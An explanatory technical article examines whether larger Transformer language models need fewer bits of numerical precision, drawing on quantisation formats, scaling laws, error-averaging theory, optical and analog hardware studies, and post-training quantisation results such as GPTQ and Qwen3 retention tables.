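# Do larger Transformer models need less numerical precision?

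## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A Transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It consists mostly of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which can number in the hundreds of billions, and it works by multiplying and adding them. Numerical precision, or bit width, is the number of bits a computer uses to store or compute one number. Using fewer bits makes rounding coarser but saves memory and energy and speeds up arithmetic. Quantisation replaces high-precision numbers with values from a small fixed set.

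The claim is that larger Transformers tolerate coarser rounding than smaller ones, and so need fewer bits per number. *Train Large, Then Compress* (2020) includes an early version as a section heading, "Larger Models Are More Robust to Quantization". In *Optical Transformers*, a study of language models on light-based computers, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023) suggested that "larger Transformers may require less output precision". The first statement is about rounding the weights that a model stores, while the second is about the precision of the results that a light detector reads out.

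Chip makers have a stake in the claim. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that, compared with its speed on 16-bit numbers, the company's GB300 chip is six times as fast on 4-bit numbers and twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. If larger models need fewer bits, chips that are faster at low precision become more valuable as models grow.

The claim matters even more to builders of analog computers, which compute with physical quantities such as light or electric current. These quantities carry noise, and Anderson and colleagues state that optical systems cannot operate at high precision. Companies and researchers are still developing analog hardware. In November 2026 the photonic chip company Q.ANT announced a processor whose light-based Fourier transforms serve a large language model, according to Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*. *MXFormer* (2026)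 describes a Transformer accelerator that multiplies inside analog memory and stores all weights and most activations in 4 bits.

Companies that serve large models care mostly about memory. *The case for 4-bit precision* (Dettmers and Zettlemoyer, 2022) reports that a model with 175 billion parameters takes up to 352 GB in 16 bits, so it would take about 88 GB in 4 bits. Memory also affects speed, because a GPU usually needs more than 100 times longer to load a number from memory than to do arithmetic with it. When a server handles few requests at once, the total number of bits in the weights largely determines the response time. In training, by contrast, most of the time goes into multiplications, according to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024).

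### Where rounding enters a Transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. Each layer transforms these vectors with a feed-forward block and an attention block. The feed-forward block multiplies each vector by large matrices of weights. The attention block combines information from different tokens. It uses further weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector for each token, then compares queries with keys to determine how much of each value to pass on.

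Almost all of this work comes down to the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

In the feed-forward block, the *w*'s are weights and the *x*'s are activations, the values passed between layers. When attention multiplies queries by keys, both lists are activations. The remaining steps, such as normalisation and the softmax function that turns attention scores into proportions, are a small part of the computation. Engineers typically leave them in 16 bits because rounding harms them more.

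Bits can be saved in three places. Weight precision is the precision of the stored parameters, activation precision is that of the values flowing through the model, and output precision is that of the result *y*. A 4-bit digital chip saves bits only on the first two. NVIDIA's chips, for example, take in 4-bit weights and activations but add up the products in 32 bits. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) explains that designers do this because a narrow running total could overflow as the products accumulate. The chip then rounds the finished sum before the next layer uses it.

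An optical computer adds all *d* products by collecting their light on one detector, instead of keeping a 32-bit running total. Random fluctuations in the detector's reading limit how many output levels can be distinguished. Anderson and colleagues therefore express output precision as a signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the exact value relative to the error added by rounding or physical noise. Findings about noisy outputs with fairly precise inputs do not carry over directly to a digital chip with coarse inputs and precise sums.

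### Number formats, scale factors and group size

An integer format with *k* bits has 2ᵏ evenly spaced values, so INT8 has 256 and INT4 has 16. A floating-point format splits its bits among a sign, an exponent, which picks a power of two, and a mantissa, which supplies the digits. Its values are therefore closer together near zero. BF16, the 16-bit format used to train most recent models until 8-bit training spread, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The usual 4-bit float, E2M1, has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, and can represent only 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

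Real weights and activations rarely fall in that range, so the computer divides them by a scale factor *s*, rounds to the nearest available value, and later multiplies by *s* to approximately recover the original. With evenly spaced values, the rounding error is at most *s*/2. Any scaled value still outside the range is replaced by the nearest value in it, which causes an error known as clipping. A larger *s* reduces clipping but increases rounding error.

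Four numbers are enough to show the difficulty. Take 0.70, −0.42, 0.26 and 0.13, and round them to 4-bit integers between −7 and 7. A scale factor of 0.10 puts the largest number exactly at 7. Division gives 7, −4.2, 2.6 and 1.3, rounding gives 7, −4, 3 and 1, and multiplication restores 0.70, −0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. No error exceeds 0.04. Now replace 0.13 with an outlier, 7.00. The scale factor has to rise to 1.00 to make room for it, and the restored values look like this:

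| | 1st number | 2nd number | 3rd number | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 | −0.42 | 0.26 | 7.00 |
| INT4, scale factor 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| INT4, scale factor 0.10, outlier clipped | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 4-bit float, scale factor 7/6 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 7.00 |

Two of the three ordinary numbers round to zero, and the third is off by more than 40%. The exact dot product with (1, 1, 1, 0) is 0.54, but the rounded one is 1.00. Clipping preserves the small numbers but shrinks the outlier to a tenth of its value. The floating-point format does somewhat better because it has more values near zero, though it still loses the 0.26. Real Transformers contain such outlier features, a few activation dimensions with values far larger than the rest.

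Using several scale factors limits the rounding error an outlier causes. If 0.70 and −0.42 share one and 0.26 and 7.00 share another, the outlier 7.00 affects only the rounding of 0.26. The group size is how many numbers share a scale factor; many papers call the group a block. A group can be a whole matrix, one row or column, or a short run of 16 to 128 numbers. Smaller groups make rounding more accurate but take more storage, since each group has its own scale factor. *MXCode* (2026) gives the storage per number as the number's bits plus the scale factor's bits divided by the group size.

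The formats that current chips support have this built in. Most belong to the MX family, an open industry standard that *MX+* (2025) describes. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's variant.

| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Group size | 8-bit scale factor | Bits per number with scale factor | Speed against BF16 on GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP8 | E5M2 or E4M3 | 32 | power of two | 8.25 | 2× |
| MXFP6 | E3M2 or E2M3 | 32 | power of two | 6.25 | 2× |
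| MXFP4 | E2M1 | 32 | power of two | 4.25 | 6× |
| NVFP4 | E2M1 | 16 | E4M3 float | 4.50 | 6× |

Two "4-bit" experiments may differ in group size, the storage they need, and how closely the scale factor fits the largest number. On this chip, reducing a model from 8 bits to 6 saves memory but not computing time.

### Rounding after training or during it

Post-training quantisation rounds a trained model's numbers to lower precision without retraining it. The simplest method rounds each number to the nearest value the format can represent. Better methods also compensate for rounding errors. The widely used GPTQ algorithm, for example, rounds a weight matrix column by column and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the errors so far. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) also describes rotations, which multiply the activations by a matrix that spreads each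 outlier over many dimensions, and multiply the weights by its inverse so that the product before rounding stays the same. The choice of method matters when comparing models of different sizes, because a method that removes outliers may help some models more than others.

Quantisation-aware training rounds the weights, and sometimes the activations, in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of the weights, rounds it afresh at every step, and applies the updates to the high-precision copy. The model can therefore learn weights that still work after rounding. Kumar and colleagues use the term only for rounding the weights alone, which does not make training more efficient, because the multiplications still run in high precision, but does help once the model is deployed.

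Low-precision training does its multiplications in few bits to reduce the computing resources that training needs. It rounds activations as well as weights and, in full-scale use, also rounds the backward pass, which computes the gradients that determine how each weight should change. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, treat the forward and backward passes separately because rounding affects them differently. Coarse weights in the forward pass restrict what the model can represent, while coarse gradients leave that unchanged but make each training step less accurate.

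### Loss and the standard scaling law

Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss gap is the loss of a quantised model minus the loss of the same or a matching model in 16 bits. Some researchers score models on benchmarks instead, and then the comparable measure is retention, the share of a model's above-chance score that remains after quantisation.

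A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss before anyone pays for a large training run. The standard one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 models:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *A*, *B*, *E*, α and β are fitted constants. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. *A*/*N*^α is the further loss of a perfectly trained model with only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*^β is the further loss from training on only *D* tokens.

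Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Substituting for *D* and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses an α of 0.35 and a *B* about 2.85 times *A*, which gives a ratio of 20. Developers often use a much higher ratio, because a small model trained for longer costs less to serve. Kumar and colleagues estimate that Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. They also warn that small differences in set-up change the fitted constants a great deal, so the form of such a law is more reliable than its constants.

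The formula does not include precision. Researchers who want to account for it either add a term for the loss gap or replace *N* with a smaller effective parameter count, which is the size of the 16-bit model that would reach the same loss.

### What "larger" and "needs less" can mean

Suppose one model has 1 billion parameters and another has 10 billion, and both trained on 200 billion tokens. The larger model has trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, against 200 for the smaller. If the larger model tolerates rounding better, the reason could be its size or its lighter training. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would make the ratios equal, but the comparison would then test whether models need less precision when parameters and data grow together, which is how developers usually build successive generations. Size can also mean width or depth, and arguments based on longer dot products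 apply only to width. Anderson and colleagues simulated 12-layer models with widths from 192 to 1,536, whereas commercial models also grow in depth.

"Needs less" is just as vague. In the weakest sense, it means a smaller loss gap at a fixed number of bits. *Train Large, Then Compress* uses the idea this way, with accuracy in place of loss. But a larger model may have a smaller gap and still need a larger share of extra parameters to make up for it, because under the standard law each extra parameter helps a large model less. With α at 0.35, a model 100 times larger has to add about five times as large a share to recover the same small loss, so the gap would have to shrink about fivefold to keep the share constant.

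In a stricter sense, the claim means that larger models need fewer bits to keep the gap under a tolerable limit. This is what a chip designer needs to know, and the answer depends on who sets the limit and whether it is a fixed amount of loss or a percentage. The required precision also changes in jumps, because hardware offers few formats between 8 and 4 bits. Engineers get intermediate steps by mixing precisions, for instance by using 6-bit activations with 4-bit weights or by keeping some layers at 8 bits.

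The third sense concerns the best use of a fixed budget. A 30-billion-parameter model in 8 bits and a 60-billion-parameter model in 4 bits both take up 30 GB, and Dettmers and Zettlemoyer ask which performs better. In training, the budget is computing time rather than memory. The time saved by lower-precision arithmetic can be used for more parameters or more tokens, so the best precision also depends on how much faster the chip runs in each format. The claim holds in this sense only if the best precision falls as the budget grows. If 4 bits were best for small and large models alike, that would be a good reason to use 4 bits, but not evidence that larger models need fewer bits.

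## Theory and a simulated optical computer: why width could replace precision

The main theoretical reason to expect wider models to need fewer bits is that rounding errors partly cancel when a layer adds up many products. Whether this helps depends on how fast the exact sum grows with width.

### Errors in a long sum

Suppose each input xᵢ of a dot product carries an error eᵢ. The computer then produces

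Σ wᵢ(xᵢ + eᵢ) = y + Σ wᵢeᵢ

If the errors are independent, average zero and have typical size σ, their variances add, so the total error has a typical size of σ × w × √d, where w is the typical size of a weight and d is the number of terms. Doubling d raises the error by only 41%.

If most of the products have the same sign, the exact sum grows in proportion to d, so the relative error falls as 1/√d. Dropping one bit doubles the distance between neighbouring values and so doubles σ. Making a layer four times as wide halves the relative error, which offsets the loss of one bit. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so at fixed depth, saving that bit takes about sixteen times as many parameters.

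If the products have random signs, they largely cancel too, and the exact sum grows only as √d. The relative error then stays the same at any width and nothing is saved. The table takes products of size 1, each with an error of about 0.1:

| Number of products | Typical total error | Sum if signs agree | Relative error | Typical sum if signs are random | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
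| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 10% |

Real Transformer layers are probably closer to the random case. Anderson and colleagues had to split weights and activations into positive and negative parts because their optical device handles only non-negative numbers, and they estimated that roughly half the entries are positive and half negative. But training aligns some weights with common patterns in the activations, so some sums grow faster than √d. The saving is therefore plausibly between zero and half a bit for each doubling of width.

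Non-negative numbers do not guarantee the saving either. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) analyzes the case where inputs and weights are 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sum of N such products averages N/4 but varies by only about 0.43√N from one input to the next. The average is the same for every input, so it gives later layers no information, and the part that does carry information again grows as √N.

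A cleverer way of rounding can recover the saving. Zhang, Zhou and Saab (2022), in *Post-training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, analysed a method that rounds a neuron's weights one at a time and chooses each rounded value to offset the error that has built up so far. For a single layer they proved that, with high probability, the squared error relative to the squared output is at most a constant times

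m log N / N

where N is the width and m the number of input samples. The absolute error hardly grows with width, whereas with independent rounding it grows as √N. Quadrupling the width then buys nearly a whole bit even if the exact sum grows only as √N. The catch is m. The bound means something only if the width is well above the number of samples, and a language model has to work on far more tokens than it has dimensions. The proof also assumes independently drawn inputs, and the experiments used image classifiers. Few other methods come with any guarantee at all, as *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) points out.

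Averaging fails when errors have a common cause. If a change in temperature or voltage shifts every input by the same amount e, the total error is e × d × (average weight), which grows as fast as the most favourable signal. Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, derived the variance of both kinds of noise. Independent noise grows with the width times the mean squared weight. Shared noise grows with the width squared times the square of the mean weight. For equally strong sources, shared noise therefore dominates once

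width × (mean weight)² > mean squared weight

a condition that *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) also gives. If the mean weight is a tenth of the typical weight, the crossover comes at a width of 100, and if it is a hundredth, at 10,000. Layers whose weights average exactly zero cancel shared noise completely. On a digital chip the nearest equivalent is clipping, because it always makes large values smaller and its errors do not average zero.

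The argument so far covers only errors in the inputs or weights. An error made after the addition cannot cancel against others in that sum, so the argument gives no reason for *output* precision to fall with width. *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (2022) gives the number of bits needed to hold every possible result exactly as about b_W + b_X + log₂n − 1, where b_W and b_X are the weight and input bits and n is the number of terms. For 8-bit numbers and 128 terms that is about 22 bits, and each doubling of n adds one more. In practice the sums rarely reach the top few bits, so a designer can amplify the signal, giving up a top bit to gain one at the bottom.

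Rounding the running total at every step is worse. According to *Statistical Rounding Error Analysis for Random Matrix Computations* (2024), the variance of the error in a sum of length n grows as n² for zero-mean data and as n³ otherwise. Relative to the sum, the error grows as √n in both cases. This is another reason for digital chips to add 4-bit products in 32 bits.

### Optical Transformers

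An optical computer makes its main error at the output, because photons reach the detector at random moments. Physicists call this shot noise. The photon count Y follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

SNR = E[Y] / √E[Y] = √E[Y]

Anderson and colleagues estimate that 8-bit output needs up to about 255² = 65,025 photons at the detector, however many terms are summed. With 192 terms, each multiplication must contribute about 340 photons, and with 1,536 terms only about 42. Photons per multiplication fall as 1/d, where d is the number of terms, as long as the required output precision and the statistics of the vectors stay the same. Wide models are attractive to optical engineers for this reason, whereas a digital chip uses roughly the same energy for every multiplication.

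Anderson and colleagues built a small optical device to measure how large the errors of real hardware are. A phone display encoded the inputs as brightness, and a spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal panel that dims each pixel by a set amount, encoded the weights. They took roughly 10,000 dot products from the first and last layers of a trained Transformer of width 768 and ran them one at a time. For the feed-forward products they kept only the 400 largest weights. They used bright light and repeated runs to remove the shot noise, leaving a systematic error of 1.3% to 2.1% of the mean output in feed-forward layers and 5.7% to 6.0% in attention. When they simulated the whole model with errors of that size in every layer, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) stayed within 1 point of the noise-free value.

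The experiment supports the error model but does not test the effect of width. All the dot products had the same width, and a computer added up the camera's pixel values, whereas the photon argument depends on one detector collecting all the light.

Anderson and colleagues varied width only in simulation. They trained four 12-layer models with widths of 192, 384, 768 and 1,536 (15 million to 416 million parameters) on a collection of Wikipedia text, then applied 8-bit quantisation-aware training. They simulated the models with shot noise added to the outputs but without systematic errors, and looked for the number of photons per multiplication at which each model matched the perplexity of an 8-bit digital model of the same size.

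The number of photons per multiplication fell nearly as 1/d, from about 340 at width 192 to 170 at width 384. Both work out to about 65,000 photons per dot product, which is what the simple estimate gives for 8 bits. The detector therefore needed the same precision at both widths.

Constant precision at the detector is a stronger result than it sounds because the device computes the positive and negative parts separately and subtracts them. The shot noise depends on all the light collected, while the useful result is only the difference. The noise model in *LIELLA* (2026), a more recent photonic design, shares this feature, since its shot noise depends on the magnitudes of the weights and not on the inputs. If signs were random and the photon total fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio of the difference would fall with width d as 1/√d, a loss of 1.5 bits between widths 192 and 1,536. The wider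 models still matched their 8-bit counterparts. Either their products cancel less than they would with random signs, or wide layers tolerate noisier results, perhaps because the next layer averages over more of them. The simulations cannot distinguish these explanations, and only the second would support the claim that wider models need less precision.

### How much the largest model proves

The suggestion that larger Transformers may need less output precision comes from a single data point, the model of width 1,536, which needed fewer photons per dot product than the constant-total rule predicts. Anderson and colleagues also cited *Train Large, Then Compress* in support, but that work concerns stored weights rather than outputs.

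There are several other possible explanations. One is that some of the photons supplied are never detected. Before the weights go onto the panel, the software divides them by the largest one, so a few outliers make most of the panel nearly opaque. When Anderson and colleagues clipped the extreme values, the photons needed dropped from 340 to 120 at width 192 and from 170 to 40 at width 384, which they attributed to more light getting through. With the same clipping, the largest model needed many photons again, so changing how the weights were prepared was enough to reverse the trend.

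The target also changed with model size, because each model had to match an 8-bit digital model of its own size rather than stay within a fixed loss gap. If 8-bit rounding hurt the largest model more than the smaller ones, the largest model's target was easier to reach.

All four models trained for about the same number of steps with the same batch size, or around 200 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 6.5 for the largest. Greater tolerance in the largest model could also come from having fewer training tokens per parameter.

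A direct test would lower the output precision at each width and see where the loss begins to rise. Anderson and colleagues did this for width 768 only, with inputs at about 5 bits and weights at 8:

| Output precision | Loss |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 3.0017 |
| 8 bits | 3.0032 |
| 7 bits | 3.0074 |
| 6 bits | 3.0335 |
| 5 bits | 3.3966 |

The loss barely changes as precision drops to 7 bits, then rises steeply below that. The same table for the other three widths would have nearly settled the question for models of this size.

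In the peer-reviewed version of March 2024, Anderson and colleagues dropped this suggestion and concluded only that the required output signal-to-noise ratio "does not increase with scale". Their energy estimates, including those for quadrillion-parameter models, never relied on the stronger claim, since they assume a constant number of photons per dot product. The four simulations support the weaker conclusion reasonably well, at least up to 416 million parameters.

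### Analog hardware since then

More recent designs limit how far the width argument applies in practice. *Green Light* (2026) compares six photonic Transformer accelerators, all at 8-bit integer precision, and settles on dot products of 128 elements. With more elements and more parallel units, optical losses and crosstalk leave too little light at each detector, and 128 elements gave the most multiplications within that limit. A vector of width 1,536 would have to be split into twelve pieces. The photon saving from longer sums would end at 128 elements, although the reading errors of the twelve pieces would still partly cancel when digital circuits add them. Anderson and colleagues wanted matrices of at least 10,000 by 10,000 in a single pass for a hundredfold energy advantage. Industry, meanwhile, has moved towards using light for communication. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for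 Large Language Models* (2026), the photonics company Lightmatter develops an optical accelerator, but its recent products are overwhelmingly for connecting chips.

Analog in-memory computing, which multiplies inside the memory cells that store the weights, faces the same trade-off at its output converters, the circuits that turn an analog sum back into bits. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier studies of language models on this hardware used small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *SMART-AIMC* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with independent random noise added to each partial sum, at 0.1 to 0.4 of the converter's smallest step. More noise made the output worse, so averaging does not make even a model of that size immune to noise.

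Other design choices can matter as much as width. In *Beyond Autoregression* (2026), simulations compared pairs of models of matching size. Diffusion language models, which refine a whole masked passage over several rounds, tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as ordinary models that commit to one token at a time. If noise behaves like rounding error, the diffusion models could use 0.5 to 1.6 fewer bits. A layer would have to be two to nine times as wide to gain as much under the most favourable version of the averaging argument. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) covers two image models and the language model Qwen3-1.7B, in one setting with 4-bit output converters. Rotating the outputs before conversion recovered most of the lost accuracy in all three models without changing their size.

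### What low precision rules out

The averaging argument deals with typical errors. Theorists have also asked whether a Transformer with few bits of precision can compute a given function at all, whatever its weights. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) shows a sharp threshold for checking whether two strings of bits are identical, as when a database looks up an ID. For every p, it constructs a version of this task, with strings of about 2p bits, that some one-layer Transformer can solve with p bits of fixed-point precision but none can solve with p − 1.

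The proof treats the two strings as held by two parties and counts how many bits must pass between them. Earlier results of this type set a minimum for the product of attention heads, width and bits of precision. Such a minimum leaves open the possibility that a wider model can work with fewer bits, but does not prove it. The threshold applies to a single layer and a particular way of feeding in the strings. It also assumes the model must get every input right, so it has little bearing on the average loss of a model with dozens of layers.

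*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) comes closer to showing that size can replace precision. It covers Transformers that simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing out one step after another. Earlier constructions kept depth and width constant, and the number of bits per activation had to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. The paper's construction lets depth and width grow logarithmically instead, so the number of bits needs to grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

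A wider model can spread information across more dimensions, with less precision in each. For example, recording a position among a million tokens takes 20 bits. A model can pack these into one precise number or use 20 dimensions that each hold 0 or 1. In the second design, the values passed between layers are only −1, 0 and 1, so coarse rounding does little damage. By one calculation, BF16 precision is enough for this design at contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, while some earlier constructions can break at short contexts even in 32 bits.

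They also trained small Transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a search. On long contexts, larger models did clearly better, whereas going from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. The experiment did not go below 16 bits, so it doesn't show how few bits would be enough. In the theory, the required precision still rises with the length of the task, but a larger model keeps that rise very slow.

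The exchange can also be ruinously expensive. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, worked out how large a Transformer of fixed depth has to be to do exact arithmetic on numbers of up to n digits:

| Task | Size with a fixed number of bits | Size with bits growing as log of input length |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | grows as n² | constant |
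| Add many numbers | faster than any polynomial | constant |
| Multiply two numbers | faster than any polynomial | grows as n² |

With few bits, a single neuron cannot hold the intermediate totals, so the model must spread them over many more neurons. No practical width is enough for long additions and multiplications. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which handled simple addition at reduced precision but got markedly worse at adding many numbers and at multiplying.

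These impossibility results depend on fixed depth. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid them by allowing more layers as the task gets longer and by having the model write down its intermediate steps. For exact calculation, then, extra depth and written-out steps can replace a good deal of precision, but extra width alone is a poor substitute for it.

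## Compressing finished models of different sizes

In theory, doubling a layer's width could save anything from nothing to half a bit, so the effect has to be measured. Post-training quantisation allows a direct test, in which researchers round trained models of several sizes to the same number of bits and compare how much each one degrades. Most of these studies round only the weights, which saves memory but leaves the arithmetic in 16 bits.

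### From RoBERTa to 175 billion parameters

In *Train Large, Then Compress*, Zhuohan Li, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a Transformer that learns by filling in masked words, at different depths and widths for one million seconds each (about eleven and a half days). They then fine-tuned the models on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying a sentence's sentiment, and rounded every weight to 8, 6 or 4 bits.

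The larger models lost less accuracy at each step. For almost every memory budget, a heavily rounded large model was more accurate than a lightly rounded small one. Rounding to fewer than 4 bits caused severe losses.

Li and colleagues also measured how much the 4-bit weights differed from the originals in models with 6, 12 and 24 layers. The error was smaller and less variable in the deeper models. The averaging argument does not explain this, because averaging reduces the error in a wide layer's output but not in each weight. Deeper models may have smaller weights, which would reduce the absolute error even if the relative error did not shrink.

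Equal training time also meant that the larger models completed fewer steps and were further from finished. Li and colleagues checked whether unfinished training explained the difference and concluded that size did.

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, took post-training quantisation to the largest open models of the time. For each layer, their algorithm looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimise

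‖WX − ŴX‖²

where W holds the original weights and X the inputs that the layer receives when the model reads a small set of sample text, the calibration data. Errors that these inputs rarely bring out cost little, so the algorithm can tolerate them. It compressed two models of about 175 billion parameters, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, to 3 or 4 bits with almost no loss, in roughly four GPU-hours each. Earlier methods, which rounded each weight to the nearest value, had kept models of that size accurate only at 8 bits. How many bits a large model "needs" therefore dropped by half in a year without any change to the model.

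The algorithm was also harder to run on larger models. It has to invert a large matrix for each layer, and rounding errors in that inversion could ruin the result. This became more likely as models grew, and above a few billion parameters it almost certainly happened in at least a few layers. Frantar and colleagues had to switch to a more stable way of computing the inverse.

A later comparison with the same algorithm shows a clear benefit of size. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, cite average scores on five benchmarks for two Llama 3.1 models at 3 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.7% to 59.2%, while the 70-billion-parameter model's fell only from 79.0% to 77.0%.

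### Four bits at every size

Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that the precision giving the best score for a given amount of memory hardly depended on model size, so a smaller drop in accuracy does not mean that a large model should use fewer bits. They ran more than 35,000 experiments on five model families (OPT, Pythia, GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ) with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, using 3 to 16 bits for the weights and always 16 for the activations. For each model they plotted the average score on four language tasks against the total number of bits in the weights.

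At a fixed memory budget, scores rose steadily as precision fell from 16 bits to 4 and the number of parameters grew to use the freed memory, but they dropped at 3 bits. The only exception was BLOOM-176B, which scored slightly higher at 3 bits than at 4, though the difference was not significant.

The curves for different precisions were almost parallel. In other words, the score of a model with N parameters at b bits was roughly

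score = f(log(N × b)) + c_b

where f is the same curve for every precision and c_b is a constant for each. The best precision is then whichever has the largest c_b, and the size of the budget makes no difference. If larger models needed fewer bits, the 3-bit curve would climb faster than the 4-bit curve and eventually overtake it.

The opposite happened in two families. The largest OPT and Pythia models scored about 35% at 3 bits, close to random guessing, whereas GPT-2 and BLOOM stayed stable. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer linked the collapse to outlier features. Storing the 2% of weight dimensions most affected by outliers in 16 bits made the models stable again and added about a quarter of a bit per weight, but 4-bit models still scored better for the memory they used.

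Parallel curves are compatible with the RoBERTa result. By the same formula, a model loses f(log 16N) − f(log 4N) + c₁₆ − c₄ when its weights go from 16 bits to 4, and only the first two terms depend on its size. If f flattens out for large models, as scores often do when they approach their ceiling, the difference between those two terms shrinks and large models lose less. The best precision for large models with a fixed amount of memory is still 4 bits.

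The main limitation is that these experiments used simple rounding without calibration data, and better methods give different results at low precision. In one side test, GPTQ at 2 bits with groups of 64 weights reached a lower perplexity (9.18) than simple rounding at 3 bits (9.99). Repeating the experiments with GPTQ on just the two largest models would have taken an estimated 5,120 GPU-days. Group size also affected the results. For 4-bit Pythia models, cutting it from 1,024 to 64 weights added only 0.24 bits per weight but improved scores almost as much as a fifth bit would have.

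Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with six newer quantization methods on Llama models of 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy kept rising with the total number of bits. Reliability, which here means how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones, was highest for medium-sized models in 4 bits. They recommend 4 bits across tasks, model families and methods, rather than fewer bits for larger models.

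### Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Zhou and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence that larger models lose less. They applied GPTQ to five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, and tested them on 11 benchmarks of common sense, factual knowledge and reasoning. Their measure was retention, the share of a model's above-chance score that survives rounding:

| Weight precision | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
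|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 100.7% | 100.8% | 100.1% | 100.2% | 100.1% |
| 4 bits | 70.8% | 80.7% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| 3 bits | 30.6% | 44.2% | 72.4% | 81.2% | 87.9% |
| 2 bits | 6.3% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 8.4% |

Larger models in this family need fewer bits to stay above a given standard. To keep about 80% of its score, a model needs 4 bits at 1.7 billion parameters but only 3 bits at 8 billion, so saving one bit takes about five times as many parameters. Under even the most favourable averaging argument, it would take sixteen times as many at fixed depth, so width is probably not the whole explanation. Zhou and colleagues attribute the effect to smaller new errors in each layer and weaker amplification of errors from one layer to the next.

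Under a stricter standard, where a model must keep 95% of its score, models with at least 4 billion parameters can use 4 bits, but none of the five can use 3. At 2 bits, every model's score collapses. An 8-billion-parameter model at 2 bits takes up the same 2 GB as a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, but it keeps 2.2% of its score, while the smaller model keeps 95.4%.

Retention also exaggerates the differences between small and large models. Suppose a small model scores 30% on a four-choice test, where guessing gives 25%, and a large one scores 75%. Losing one percentage point removes a fifth of the small model's above-chance score and a fiftieth of the large one's. The near-perfect 8-bit results suggest that random noise in the measure is small, but equal absolute losses would still look like a benefit of size.

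The benefit depends on the task. At 3 bits, the smallest model kept 55.3% of its common-sense score but only 15.5% of its knowledge score and 20.9% of its reasoning score. The largest kept 93.7%, 83.6% and 86.4%. Testing only common sense would have made the small models look much more robust to compression than they are. Three of the four tasks Dettmers and Zettlemoyer used were common-sense tests of this kind.

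The rounding method matters even more. Zhou and colleagues compared GPTQ with simple round-to-nearest and two other methods at 3 bits. AWQ protects the weights that large activations make important. SPQR stores outlier weights at higher precision, so its models use slightly more than 3 bits per weight on average. These are the retention figures for two sizes of Qwen3:

| Method, 3 bits | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Gain from size |
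|---|---|---|---|
| Round-to-nearest | 37.9% | 64.0% | 26.1 points |
| AWQ | 82.7% | 87.1% | 4.4 points |
| GPTQ | 83.3% | 90.8% | 7.5 points |
| SPQR | 91.2% | 94.5% | 3.3 points |

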